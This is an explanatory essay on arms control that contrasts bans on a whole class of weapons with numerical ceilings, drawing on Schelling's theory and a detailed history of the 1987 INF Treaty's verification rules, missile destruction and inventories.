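# Banning a whole class of weapons compared with capping its numbers

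## What a ban and a ceiling each forbid

In arms control, states, usually rivals, agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. The two main kinds of limit are class bans and numerical ceilings. A class ban sets the permitted number at zero, so no party may possess any weapon of the defined kind. A numerical ceiling permits the weapon up to an agreed number, and the weapons a party may keep under it are its residual force. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was a class ban on US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was a ceiling that allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads.

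Older writing, such as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?*, calls a cap "quantitative" and a ban "qualitative", and counts bans on some aspect of a weapon as qualitative along with bans on whole types. It adds "horizontal" agreements, which stop countries from acquiring a weapon that others already have. The main example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and aims to keep everyone else from joining them. Other agreements restrict use or testing. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of gas and germ weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted nuclear test explosions but not arsenals. None of these rules on spread, use or testing limits how many weapons an existing owner may keep.

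### Where the class begins and ends

Both a ban and a cap require a definition of the weapons they cover. In *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Gessert and Cover (1976) treated a ban as a quantity limit of zero. They also pointed out that even a pure cap depends on someone's judgment about which qualities put a weapon in the category. Negotiators who choose a ban therefore don't have to agree on a number, but they still have to agree on which weapons it covers.

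The INF Treaty shows how narrow a banned class can be. Supporters of disarmament praise it for eliminating an entire category of weapons, but Maurer notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that it covered only land-based missiles in one band of ranges, and only two countries. A missile of the same range was legal on a ship or an aircraft. A ground-launched missile that flew 490 km was also legal, so each side had a reason to quarrel over how far the other's missiles could really fly.

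At League of Nations negotiations in the early 1930s, Britain in particular wanted to prohibit offensive weapons and allow defensive ones. Most delegations professed to agree, but they could never settle which weapons were which. Gessert and Cover blame political infighting and a habit of focusing on the weapons while ignoring the operations they would serve. A tank, for example, can lead an invasion or plug a gap in a defence. The line is even harder to draw for dual-use items, which have both lawful civilian uses and prohibited military ones, because their legality depends on the owner's purpose.

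### Checking, breaking out and going around

Parties to a treaty use verification to judge whether the others are complying. A state may rely on national technical means, which are its own remote monitoring systems, mainly satellites. A treaty may also provide for on-site inspections, in which one party's inspectors visit another party's facilities.

A single missile seen on a road violates a ban, but monitors can't tell whether it violates a ceiling until somebody has counted the rest. Negotiators can make some violations of a ceiling easier to identify by including a local zero, a rule that any item outside a declared place or without a tag is a violation, whatever the total. But a ban requires confidence that no such weapons exist anywhere, including indoors. Gessert and Cover thought that production was generally easier to monitor than research, but still warned that a complete ban on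 production "might be very difficult to verify". They also assumed that states would not trust outside inspectors with their security, so an agreement was feasible mainly where each state could verify it alone. The INF negotiators dropped that assumption eleven years later.

Breakout is a rapid or secret move beyond a treaty's limits to gain an advantage before others can respond. The size of the advantage depends on what the others still have. If a state hides 50 warheads while both sides lawfully keep 1,000, it has 1,050 against 1,000 and probably cannot do much with the difference. Under a ban, the same state would have 50 warheads against none. That advantage seems less dangerous if the ban covers only one class of weapons and the other side has plenty of others.

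Displacement is when a state, without cheating, moves money, missions or capability from a restricted system to a permitted one. For example, a state banned from putting missiles on trucks might put them on submarines instead, and one that has reached its ceiling on launchers might fit more warheads to each missile.

### Why "none" may hold better than "some"

The best-known theoretical argument for a complete ban comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) argues that people who cannot talk to each other coordinate by looking for a focal point, an option that each expects the other to find obvious. Schelling's example is the Second World War, in which the belligerents held back from using poison gas largely without negotiating. They might have settled on allowing gas only against soldiers, or only by defenders, and some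 such rule might have been fairer. But both sides could understand "no gas" without discussion, while a rule allowing some gas would have left open how much, where and in what circumstances.

Schelling proposed a test in which several people sit apart and each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in whatever detail they like, such as size, targets, warning and who may fire. They win a prize only if all the answers match. He predicted that people who wrote a simple limit based on kind would find partners and that the rest would find few or none, but he reported no trial. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* (1966), reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he contrasts zero with a higher limit by asking why, if ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, eleven, twenty or a hundred are not.

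A limit of kind holds partly because breaches are easy to detect. On Schelling's account, it also holds because crossing it is an overt and dramatic act, after which neither side knows where the next stopping place is. An army that has crossed a border by one mile has no obvious reason to halt at two. Both sides therefore have a motive to stay behind the line even when a small step over it would be useful. The nuclear taboo outlasted strong efforts by US officials to remove it, which Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture, reposted by LessWrong as *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*. In October 1953 John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, said that the United States must somehow remove the taboo. Weeks later President Eisenhower approved a policy document that put nuclear weapons on a level with other munitions. Six months after that, American officials told a NATO meeting that the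 weapons had in effect become conventional.

Schelling was writing about tacit limits on the use of weapons during a war, when enemies can hardly communicate. Treaty negotiators can talk for years and agree on a number, such as 1,550, that need not have been obvious to anyone beforehand. Schelling thought that explicit bargaining also relies on options that stand out, so his argument probably applies to treaties on possession too, though less strongly and mostly in the years after signature, when a government has to decide whether a small excess matters.

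A single violation can also undo a limit of zero, while a ceiling remains mostly intact if a party exceeds it by three weapons. Schelling expected that the main inhibition on using nuclear weapons in limited war might disappear with their first use, because the precedent would discredit it.

### Why some may be safer than none

Schelling also supplied much of the case against treating zero as the goal. He wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) with Morton Halperin. In *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), Michael Krepon calls it the most important book on the subject and quotes its three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to curtail the violence of a war that happens anyway. Having fewer weapons is not one of these aims, though it may help or hinder them. Schelling and Halperin named no final state, such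 as general disarmament, that treaties should move towards.

Their reasoning is based on crisis stability, which Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, identifies as the central idea of this school. If striking first brings a large advantage, two governments that both prefer peace may still go to war because each fears that the other is about to attack. Stability therefore depends on whether each side's forces would survive a first strike. Schelling (2005), in the 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, thought it very unlikely that a measure's effect on stability would correspond to whether it meant more weapons or fewer. A ban on missile submarines, for example, could make war more likely if they are good mainly at hiding and retaliating, but less likely if they are good mainly at getting close for a strike without warning.

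In the essay, Schelling also gives reasons to distrust narrowly drawn bans. They rest on strategic analysis that goes out of date. Negotiators might ban very accurate missile guidance because it favours the attacker, then learn that mobile missiles, which are hard to attack, had depended on it. Schelling also thought that the narrower a measure is, the more likely it is to favour one side. He observed that Americans disagreed more about a ban on small nuclear tests than about a ban on tests of every size. This supports broad bans, which is a little at odds with the rest of his case.

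Half a century later he applied the same reasoning to a world without nuclear weapons. In the passage that First Things (2009) quotes, he argued that a dozen or more states would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans to rebuild nuclear weapons", and that every crisis would become a nuclear crisis, because whichever state got the first few weapons could coerce the others or strike before they caught up. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a response to the essay, Bollfrass (2009) picked out two objections to abolition, that nobody could verify it and that a state in a major crisis would find the weapons irresistible. Both objections are serious against abolishing all nuclear arms, but they are much weaker against a ban such as the INF Treaty, whose parties kept thousands of other warheads they could use to respond to cheating.

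Governments may not have followed this theory. In *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), Cameron questions the usual view that US policymakers designed their treaties with Moscow mainly for stability. Maurer finds that policymakers have often used the same agreement to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage. A government may well choose a ban or a ceiling because it expects the other side to give up more.

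### Two American studies from 1976

By the mid-1970s many analysts held that the arms race had become a contest more of quality than of numbers, and the US arms control agency wanted to know whether treaties could restrain the quality of conventional (non-nuclear) weapons. In July 1976 it received two studies titled *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, one by Gessert and Cover and the other by Dudzinsky and Digby (1976), which came from the research corporation RAND.

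Dudzinsky and Digby saw three incentives for qualitative constraints: better security for the superpowers and their allies, savings, and fewer catastrophic instabilities. The strictest constraint would prohibit developing, testing, producing and deploying every weapon that met an agreed performance description. They judged that a mixture of qualitative and quantitative limits might be more acceptable to the United States. They also worried about which weapons to limit. In the short and medium term, governments should consider large, traditional weapons, but these were already becoming more expensive and more vulnerable to precision weapons. Over the long term, governments would have to control small, efficient modern weapons, which are presumably the hardest to find and count.

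Gessert and Cover set four conditions for a workable constraint. The restricted item must be distinctive enough that no permitted item does the same job. Governments must be able to control it, outsiders must be able to detect a violation reliably and in time, and the parties that comply must have a way to respond when they detect one. Research fails the detection condition almost completely. Field tests of large missiles meet it better because other states can see them.

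They were also unsure how often a constraint would be desirable. Precision guidance could cut the number of bombs needed to destroy a target by a factor of ten or more and reduce damage to whatever stood nearby, so banning it might make war more destructive. The United States would also be giving up a technological lead. Their first argument for constraints was that each side's improvement forces the other to pay for a counter, and an agreement could spare both the expense. They ended by endorsing a few constraints and listed a ban on producing advanced vehicle armour among the candidates for further study. Apart from the ban on biological weapons, they found no case in which states had adopted a complete ban on producing a type of weapon.

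### Five questions for comparing treaties

Theory leaves the choice open, so the record of actual treaties has to carry much of the weight. Five questions apply to every case:

1. Can the other parties recognise a violation when they see one?
2. Is the norm clear? A norm here is a shared expectation about what states may do, and it is clear if officials and the public can tell what it forbids without a technical annex.
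3. What did the parties destroy? A ceiling above current stocks removes nothing, and neither does a ban on a weapon that nobody has built.
4. Where did the capability go? If the same missions moved to permitted weapons, the number destroyed overstates the change.
5. How long did the treaty last? Ceilings often carry an expiry date and bans usually do not, so the bare count of years can mislead.

Two cases never differ only in the form of the treaty. Jervis, writing as the Cold War wound down, thought that arms control was succeeding more because of political change inside the Soviet Union than because of intellectual ingenuity or new technology. The INF Treaty dates from those years, so some of the apparent advantage of a ban may be due to Mikhail Gorbachev.

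## The INF Treaty: how verification changed when 100 warheads became zero

The INF talks of 1987 are a rare case in which a proposed treaty changed from a cap to a ban while most of its other terms stayed the same. In March, the American delegation in Geneva proposed letting the United States and the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads each on their longer-range INF missiles, those with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 km. In September, it proposed that they keep none. The Americans drafted verification rules for both versions, so comparing the drafts shows which rules they dropped when the limit became zero.

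The fullest account is the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a staff paper for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which was then considering the treaty. The agency wanted the Senate to approve the treaty and gave most of the credit to American persistence, so its praise needs some discounting, but its record of who proposed what, and when, is more useful.

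The dispute began with the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 km, which the Soviet Union started to deploy in 1977. NATO responded in 1979 with a plan to deploy 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 American ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, and to negotiate at the same time. President Reagan's first proposal, in 1981, was the "zero option", under which both sides would give up all their longer-range INF missiles. When the Soviet Union refused, he offered ceilings instead, and his negotiators suggested a series of levels between 50 and 450 warheads. The Soviet Union refused those too, and walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the American missiles began to arrive.

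The talks resumed in March 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle on 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. The Soviet Union would keep its 100 in Asia, and the United States would keep its at home. At three warheads per missile, that limit would have left the Soviet Union 33 SS-20s.

### The rules for a ceiling of 100

The Americans presented a draft treaty on this basis on 4 March 1987 and the verification provisions eight days later. Each side would give the other a detailed inventory and keep it up to date. Each would declare the areas and facilities where it held the missiles, and could hold them nowhere else. Inspectors would watch the destruction or conversion of surplus missiles, monitor declared facilities continuously, and make short-notice visits to suspect sites, meaning undeclared places that a party might be using. Both sides would also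 stop encrypting the engineering data that missiles broadcast during test flights.

Under the plan officials described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, each side would station about 200 people at six to 14 facilities in the other's territory. Neither side could refuse a visit to a suspect site, so in principle the Soviets could ask to see CIA headquarters. One official doubted that they would, because the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's. The United States had little information to start with, since the Soviets encoded more than 90% of their test data and no American had yet seen an SS-20.

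The plan was this extensive partly because a country allowed to keep 33 missiles must also be allowed to support them. The agency explains that production and flight tests could not be banned because residual forces were expected to remain. An owner keeping missiles for decades presumably has to replace them at some point and fire one now and then to check that the others still work. Under the March draft, a new SS-20 leaving the factory might therefore have been a legitimate replacement, and a test flight would have been routine. Inspectors could not have objected to either, so they would have had to keep a running count, with people at factories, repair shops and bases for as long as the treaty lasted.

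The Soviet draft of 27 April followed much of this scheme but left out suspect-site visits and inspections to check the opening inventory. By June the two sides disagreed widely about suspect sites. The Americans wanted a quota of mandatory visits to sites where INF missiles might be present. These could be any facilities that either government owned or operated, at home or in the countries that hosted its missiles. The Soviets wanted access to American bases in third countries worldwide.

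According to the agency, American diplomats said in Moscow in April and again in Geneva in June that the last 100 warheads were causing much of the trouble. The Soviets seem to have understood the American position differently. In records described by the National Security Archive (2019), Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Politburo on 16 April that the Americans wanted to keep the 100 and opposed a global zero. In the Archive's view, Gorbachev had just offered Secretary of State George Shultz both the longer-range and the shorter-range zero, and Shultz probably had no instructions to accept.

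### What the move to zero made possible

Gorbachev publicly accepted double global zero on 22 July 1987, in an interview with an Indonesian newspaper. Both countries would now eliminate their shorter-range INF missiles (500 to 1,000 km) along with the longer-range ones. The White House predicted the same day that this would make verification easier (Reagan Library, 1987).

Reagan announced the new American draft on 14 September, calling it a logical progression from a text that reduced the missiles to a set level (Reagan Library, 1987). The new draft added a ban on producing or flight-testing any INF missile, which the March draft could not include.

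The ban on testing depended on how quickly the parties eliminated their missiles, as well as on the limit being zero. The Soviets still wanted five years to get rid of theirs, and a government that holds missiles for five more years will want to test them. The agency considered a total ban on production and testing possible only when Soviet negotiators accepted a three-year period in October.

Once the missiles were gone, a single test flight or newly built missile would be a violation. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Verification* that Shultz thought a total ban was easier to police than a numerical limit.

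Worry about a secret force also shaped the rules for destroying missiles. The Soviets wanted to destroy some missiles by launching them. The Americans objected at first because data from the launches could help the Soviets keep hidden missiles reliable. The treaty let each side launch up to 100 longer-range missiles in the first six months, but the missiles could broadcast only the data needed for range safety. Either side could also burn missile stages in place, without measuring instruments attached. Both sides wanted to keep using booster rockets of similar range for research, so the treaty limited each to 35 launchers for these boosters and required their stages to be distinct from those of the banned missiles.

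Once the limit became zero, the Americans dropped several of their earlier demands. They gave up the option of converting missiles to permitted types, such as turning a Pershing II into a shorter-range Pershing IB, so inspectors no longer had to track parts reused in other missiles. They also withdrew the demand to station inspectors permanently at factories, repair shops and storage sites. Dewey (1987), a critic at the conservative Heritage Foundation, wrote in *The Verification Issue* that the August plan still included short-notice visits to a handful of pre-selected facilities for five to ten years after the missiles were gone, but none at facilities in Europe. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Prospects brighten for superpower arms accord* (1987) that sites with longer-range missiles would remain open to such visits until the elimination period ended.

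| | March 1987 proposal (100 warheads) | August and September 1987 proposals (zero) | Treaty of December 1987 (zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and flight tests | Allowed for the residual force | Banned | Banned |
| Surplus missiles | Destroy or convert | Destroy | Destroy |
| Continuous monitoring of plants | Yes | Withdrawn | One plant in each country |
| Short-notice visits to declared sites | All, indefinitely | A few after elimination | Current and former missile sites |
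| Visits to suspect sites | On demand, with no refusal | Sharply limited | Specified locations only |

Some verification demands survived the change to zero. The Soviets at first thought inspectors should count the missiles their hosts showed them. The Americans thought inspectors should establish that a site held no more than its owner had declared, which meant looking in places the owner had not pointed out. The Soviets eventually agreed that, at an inspected site, they would open every structure and container large enough to hold a banned missile, stage or launcher. Each party also had to disclose its forces in unusual detail before destroying them, and the other could check the inventory on site within 90 days of the treaty's entry into force.

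The INF Treaty ran to about 200 pages, whereas the strategic arms agreements of 1972 had covered missile defences in six typewritten pages and offensive weapons in a page and a half. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the main reason for the length was the effort to make compliance completely certain. The ban simplified what monitors had to judge, but defining the missiles, destroying them and watching the destruction still took a great deal of work.

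### Why the Americans stopped asking to look anywhere

Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* attributed the simpler verification only partly to global zero. They said the main reason was that US intelligence agencies and European allies opposed Soviet inspections near sensitive Western sites. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy did not want visits where inspectors might observe intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology, and Britain and West Germany objected to visits near their own bases. Global zero also helped, the officials said, because the Soviets would have to destroy the assembly and maintenance facilities that a secret force would need.

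The agency's overview gives a similar explanation in milder language. Any right of inspection would apply to both sides, so the US government weighed what it might learn in the Soviet Union against what Soviet inspectors might see in American laboratories and private factories. It settled for less than "anywhere, anytime" inspections. Time called this an extraordinary turnaround for Reagan, who had attacked President Carter's SALT II treaty for its weak verification.

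The Soviet position on inspections also changed between March and August, which makes it a little harder to attribute the change in verification to the move from 100 warheads to zero. Moscow had rejected foreign inspectors for decades, and few American officials expected it to accept the March package in full, so the United States risked little by proposing it. Then the Soviets accepted the "any time and place" idea, which surprised the Americans, according to the National Security Archive, and offered to go further. Western intelligence agencies now had to consider the prospect of actual Soviet inspectors, and they might well have forced a retreat from the idea even if the ceiling of 100 warheads had survived.

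The START negotiations offer a partial check on this. In December 1987 the same government was negotiating that treaty, which would reduce strategic weapons to a ceiling of about 6,000 warheads a side. It had the same secrets to protect, yet it still sought suspect-site inspections. Paul Nitze, who had led the INF delegation at the start and now advised Reagan on arms control, explained why in a speech a week after the INF Treaty was signed. The speech is in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said START needed those inspections because it would limit the number of weapons rather than ban them. This suggests that zero was more than a pretext, though the two sides had so far agreed on START inspections only in principle, and American enthusiasm had faded before when the details came into view.

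The bans on production and testing are therefore the clearest gain from going to zero, since everyone agreed that a residual force had stood in their way. The retreat on inspecting suspect sites owed more to American secrecy than to zero, though zero made the retreat easier to defend.

### A permitted missile that looked like a banned one

In October 1987, with a summit approaching, Soviet negotiators disclosed that the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover, had a first stage "outwardly similar, though not interchangeable" with that of the banned SS-20. (The first stage is the lowest section, which lifts the rest off the ground.) The same plant at Votkinsk had assembled both missiles, so an inspector who saw a first stage leave the plant could not easily tell by eye which missile it belonged to.

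The negotiators dealt with this partly by writing a narrower rule. According to the State Department's analysis in the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), a party could build a longer-range ballistic missile with no more than one stage that resembled a stage of a banned missile. The rule banned a second such stage outright, but compliance still had to be verified.

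So continuous monitoring returned, this time at the Soviets' suggestion, although the agency had concluded that a ban on production made monitors at the factory gate not essential. Americans would watch the gate at Votkinsk, and in exchange Soviet inspectors would watch a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made stages for the Pershing II. Each side could station 30 inspectors, who could use non-damaging imaging equipment to look inside every missile canister that came out. Eight times a year, they could also have the end of a canister opened, if it was in the agreed range of sizes, and measure the stages inside.

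A second measure dealt with missiles already deployed. Dewey had warned in August that SS-20 and SS-25 bases looked alike, that the launchers were very similar, and that the Soviets had converted some bases from one missile to the other. Inspectors had no right to enter SS-25 bases, which belonged to the strategic forces. Instead, the Soviets agreed to open the sliding roofs of the garages at short notice, bring out the SS-25s on their launchers and leave them in view of American satellites, up to six times a year during the elimination period.

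Cruise missiles raised a similar difficulty because some plants made both ground-launched ones, which the treaty would ban, and sea-launched ones, which it would not. The Los Angeles Times' *Accord Believed Near on Missile Plant Inspection* reported that the United States had apparently agreed to permanent monitoring of its cruise missile plants. The treaty instead gave the Soviets the right to monitor the plant at Magna, Utah.

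The arrangements at Votkinsk then became an issue in the Senate. In May 1988 David Boren and William Cohen, the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, recommended delaying the vote on the treaty because of a dispute over on-site inspection, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *INF Treaty in Trouble*. The two governments resumed negotiations and confirmed that American inspectors could inspect SS-25s as they left the factory. The committee claims part of the credit for this in its *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1989). It also pressed for clearer wording on which types of missile the treaty banned, and obtained a promise of money for better intelligence collection.

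In 1976 Gessert and Cover had asked that a restricted weapon be distinctive enough that no permitted item could do its job. The case of the SS-20 shows that, for a ban to be simple to monitor, the weapon must also look different from anything permitted. Otherwise, inspectors have to examine the permitted items one by one, much as they would under a numerical ceiling.

### What one sighting proves

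A calculation shows how much difference a limit of zero can make to a monitor. Suppose a ceiling of 100 warheads allows 33 three-warhead SS-20s, and a cheating state hides 20 more. Suppose also that each missile, lawful or hidden, has an independent 5% chance of showing up on satellite images in a given month. These figures are illustrative, since the real chance of spotting an SS-20 was secret and must have varied with the weather and the hiding place. With *n* missiles, the chance of at least one sighting is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

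| Rule | Missiles if the state complies | Chance of a sighting | Missiles if it cheats | Chance of a sighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100 warheads | 33 | 82% | 53 | 93% |
| Zero | 0 | 0% | 20 | 64% |

Under a limit of 100 warheads, a photograph of an SS-20 missile is weak evidence of cheating, because one is likely to turn up whether or not the Soviet Union is complying. An analyst who starts with a 20% suspicion of cheating should raise it only to about 22%. Under a complete ban, the same photograph should make the analyst certain of cheating, provided that the missile really is an SS-20.

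Counting the sightings would help somewhat, since four or more in a month would occur about 8% of the time if the state complied and 27% if it cheated. That difference might justify questioning the state, but hardly accusing it of a breach. To prove a breach of the ceiling from images alone, the analyst would need to find 34 different missiles and be sure of not having counted any twice.

The 5% figure is a high estimate for hidden missiles. Dewey pointed out that an SS-20, at 56 feet long, would fit in any tunnel or moderately sized building, and that satellites had been counting canisters and garages rather than missiles. If each hidden missile has a 1% chance of appearing, the chance of a sighting in a month under a total ban falls from 64% to 18%. Under a ban, a single sighting is conclusive and a monitor can keep looking month after month, although hidden weapons are no easier to find.

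Lookalikes undermine even that. Suppose that in 30% of months, somebody reports an SS-20 that is really an SS-25. With the original 5% chance of spotting each hidden missile, a report now raises the analyst's suspicion from 20% to only about 38%. The canister imaging and the garage roofs were meant to prevent roughly this problem.

### Recovering part of the advantage with a local zero

The Reykjavik formula already banned INF missiles from Europe. If the cheating state in the example keeps all 20 of its extra missiles there, the monitor in Europe has the same chance of seeing a missile as under a complete ban, which is 64%, compared with 0% if the state complies. If it keeps only ten there, the chance falls to 40%. The other ten are in Asia among the 33 lawful missiles, where the monitor would probably see a missile even if the state complied.

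A careful cheater would put all 20 missiles in Asia. The SS-20 was mobile, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency noted that missiles based outside Europe could still reach much of NATO. Checking only that Europe had no missiles would not reveal the violation until they moved west.

In March 1987 the United States sought to make the permitted area as small as possible. Missiles or parts found outside the declared places would count as violations, and according to the Los Angeles Times, the United States wanted all the remaining Soviet missiles at a single base near Novosibirsk. The Soviet proposal was much looser, barring missiles only west of 80 degrees east. A single base would have meant a limit of zero everywhere else in the country. To cheat, the Soviets would have had to risk discovery of extra missiles outside the base or keep them at the base, where inspectors could count them.

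The final treaty used the same device for its first three years, when the parties still held missiles and the limit was in effect a cap that fell over time. A longer-range missile could be in a declared deployment area, at a declared support facility or in transit between them. According to the State Department's analysis, a missile anywhere else was a violation. Transit was a weak point because a journey could take up to 25 days and the owner had until 48 hours after it ended to report it. Analysts who saw a missile on a road in a satellite photograph might therefore wait weeks to learn whether the journey was lawful. The parties closed most of this gap for shorter-range missiles by allowing them to travel only to the places where they would be destroyed.

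A local zero allows the activity that supports the permitted missiles to continue. Under the March draft, the Soviet Union could have gone on building, testing and repairing SS-20s and training their crews at the declared sites. That experience would have been just as useful to a hidden force. A global zero ends this lawful activity along with the missiles, so it can't serve as cover for a hidden force.

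### Whether cheating pays more at zero

The usual objection to a ban is that it makes cheating easier to prove but also more rewarding, because breakout brings a larger advantage when the other side has none of the weapon. In the example, the 20 hidden SS-20s would give their owner 160 warheads against the other side's 100 under the ceiling, and 60 against none under the ban. Dewey did not compare a ban with a ceiling, but he most feared a secret force that Moscow might unveil during a crisis, when the United States would have no time to respond.

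Small violations are easier to tolerate under a high cap than under a ban. John Rhinelander, legal adviser to the American delegation for the 1972 missile defence treaty, told the Los Angeles Times that trying to rule out a 6,001st warhead under START would make verification almost impossibly cumbersome. Earlier treaties had avoided the problem through a tacit understanding that monitors could detect gross violations and that small ones had no military significance.

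General Bernard Rogers, who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe for eight years, gave a reason to think the imbalance would matter. His article appears in the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a set of briefing papers for the agency's director. He argued that NATO needed land-based missiles that were certain to reach Soviet territory, and that without them it would depend on ageing plans to fly F-111 bombers from England against improving air defences. He objected to the ban itself, and his objection would have applied even if the Soviets complied perfectly. But if he was right that nothing else could replace the Pershing II, a Soviet government that kept some SS-20s would have had an advantage NATO could not easily offset.

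Nitze replied in part that NATO would still have about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe, some of them able to reach deep into the Soviet Union. Ralph Earle, Carter's chief arms control negotiator, similarly argued that Moscow could aim intercontinental missiles at Europe, as it had before the SS-20. There is little reason to hide a banned missile if a permitted one can hit the same target.

Nitze conceded that the Soviets could hide a missile somewhere and that only inspections anywhere, at any time, could offer hope of ruling it out. But he also argued that they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without detection, and that without these things the force would lose its military significance. The bans on production and testing therefore make a hidden stock less useful each year, as well as making individual violations recognisable.

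This argument is good for a ban that has been in force for a decade but weaker in the first year. In 1988 the SS-20s were in working order and their crews knew how to fire them. Nitze didn't estimate how fast the missiles and the crews' skills would deteriorate. The SS-25 may also have slowed that deterioration, since its crews would keep operating very similar launchers and its factory would keep making a similar first stage.

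The size of any early hidden force depended on the opening inventory, which was in dispute. The Soviets declared 650 SS-20s. A February 1988 newspaper report, which the CIA kept with Nitze's speech, described a Pentagon quarrel in which the Defense Secretary reportedly asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower a higher estimate. Dewey had argued in August that reducing to zero would ease the counting problem. In his example, a state has 800 launchers but the West believes it has 440. After a cut of half, the West would expect 220 launchers and the state would have 400. With a limit of zero, no one has to calculate how many launchers should remain, because any that are left are illegal, but the limit can't reveal missiles that the owner never declared.

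The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence heard testimony on this question, including the Pentagon's view of how much cheating would be militarily significant, and put its findings in a 350-page classified report. The treaty's schedule fits the view that the early years were the risky ones. Inspectors checked the inventory in the first 90 days, and the satellite inspections of SS-25 garages took place during the three years of elimination, when a hidden SS-20 would still have been in nearly its best condition.

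## The INF Treaty: what was destroyed and what took its place

In July and August 1988, American and Soviet inspectors visited about 160 sites to check the missile inventories that the two governments had exchanged. The inventories totaled 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, and the two countries had destroyed them all by the end of May 1991. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* gives the numbers by type.

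| Owner | Missile | Description | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | SS-20 | Mobile ballistic missile with three warheads | 654 |
| Soviet Union | SS-4 | Older ballistic missile with one warhead | 149 |
| Soviet Union | SS-5 | Older ballistic missile with one warhead | 6 |
| Soviet Union | SSC-X-4 | Cruise missile that never entered service | 80 |
| Soviet Union | SS-12 | Shorter-range ballistic missile | 718 |
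| Soviet Union | SS-23 | Shorter-range ballistic missile | 239 |
| United States | Pershing II | Ballistic missile with one warhead | 234 |
| United States | BGM-109G | Cruise missile with one warhead | 443 |
| United States | Pershing IA | Shorter-range ballistic missile | 169 |

The total overstates the force the treaty took out of service. In November 1987 the two governments listed only 1,286 of the missiles as deployed, fewer than half. The rest were mostly in storage or at repair and training sites, and they included every Pershing IA. The SS-4 and SS-5 were becoming obsolete, and the Soviet Union was already replacing them with the SS-20. A stored missile is not ready for use, but it still has some military value because a crew can load it onto a launcher that has already fired.

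The missiles carried a small part of each side's nuclear arsenal. The Los Angeles Times' *Treaty to Bring Pressure for New NATO Arms* reported in September 1987 that the Soviet Union would give up more than 1,565 warheads on 683 missiles, while the United States would give up 364 single-warhead missiles and cancel the deployment of 224 more. Each side also had about 12,000 deployed strategic warheads before the first START treaty, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The INF warheads equaled about 13% of the Soviet strategic force and 3% of the American one. They made up about 4% of the total Soviet stockpile and just under 2% of the American one, which later estimates put at roughly 40,000 and 23,000 warheads.

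### How the missiles were destroyed

A protocol to the treaty, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet Socialist Republics*, set rules for destroying the missiles so that nobody could put them back together. The owner had to announce the work at least 30 days ahead and bring the missiles to one of 12 elimination sites, eight Soviet and four American. Longer-range missiles had to leave their bases in complete military units. An inspector from the other side recorded the type and number of the missiles, looked inside the launch canisters if necessary, and watched the destruction. Both sides then signed a record of it.

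How crews destroyed a missile depended on its design. They burned or blew up the stages of solid-fuel missiles such as the Pershing II, then burned, crushed or exploded any remaining nozzles and motor casings. They could blow up an SS-20 inside its canister. The SS-4 used liquid fuel, so they cut off its engine nozzles and cut its propellant tanks in half. They cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise and cut off the wings and tail. These cuts had to avoid the assembly joints, because a mechanic could bolt a missile back together if it had been separated at a joint.

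The treaty treated launchers less evenly. American crews had to cut the chassis of a Pershing II launcher into two roughly equal pieces. Soviet crews had to remove the SS-20's launching equipment and cut up its main parts, but they had to cut only 78 centimetres off the chassis behind the rear axle, which presumably left a working heavy truck.

The Soviet Union also destroyed 72 SS-20s by firing them from two bases in Siberia in the autumn of 1988, when the treaty allowed up to 100 such launches. Crews fired the missiles one at a time, at least six hours apart. They had to ignite every stage and could not use the missiles as targets for testing missile defences. The other 582 SS-20s went to Kapustin Yar, a test range near the Caspian Sea, and to Sarny. The Soviet Union destroyed the last one at Kapustin Yar in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the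 American inspection agency's official history.

A few missiles escaped the furnace and the saw. Each side could disable up to 15 and put them on display.

### The warheads went home

The protocol allowed a missile's owner to remove the "nuclear warhead device and guidance elements" before the missile reached the elimination site. Crews then crushed the empty front section. Richter notes that the treaty had no provisions for counting, verifying or dismantling nuclear warheads. Each country could therefore store the nuclear devices, take them apart or use them in another weapon, without telling the other which.

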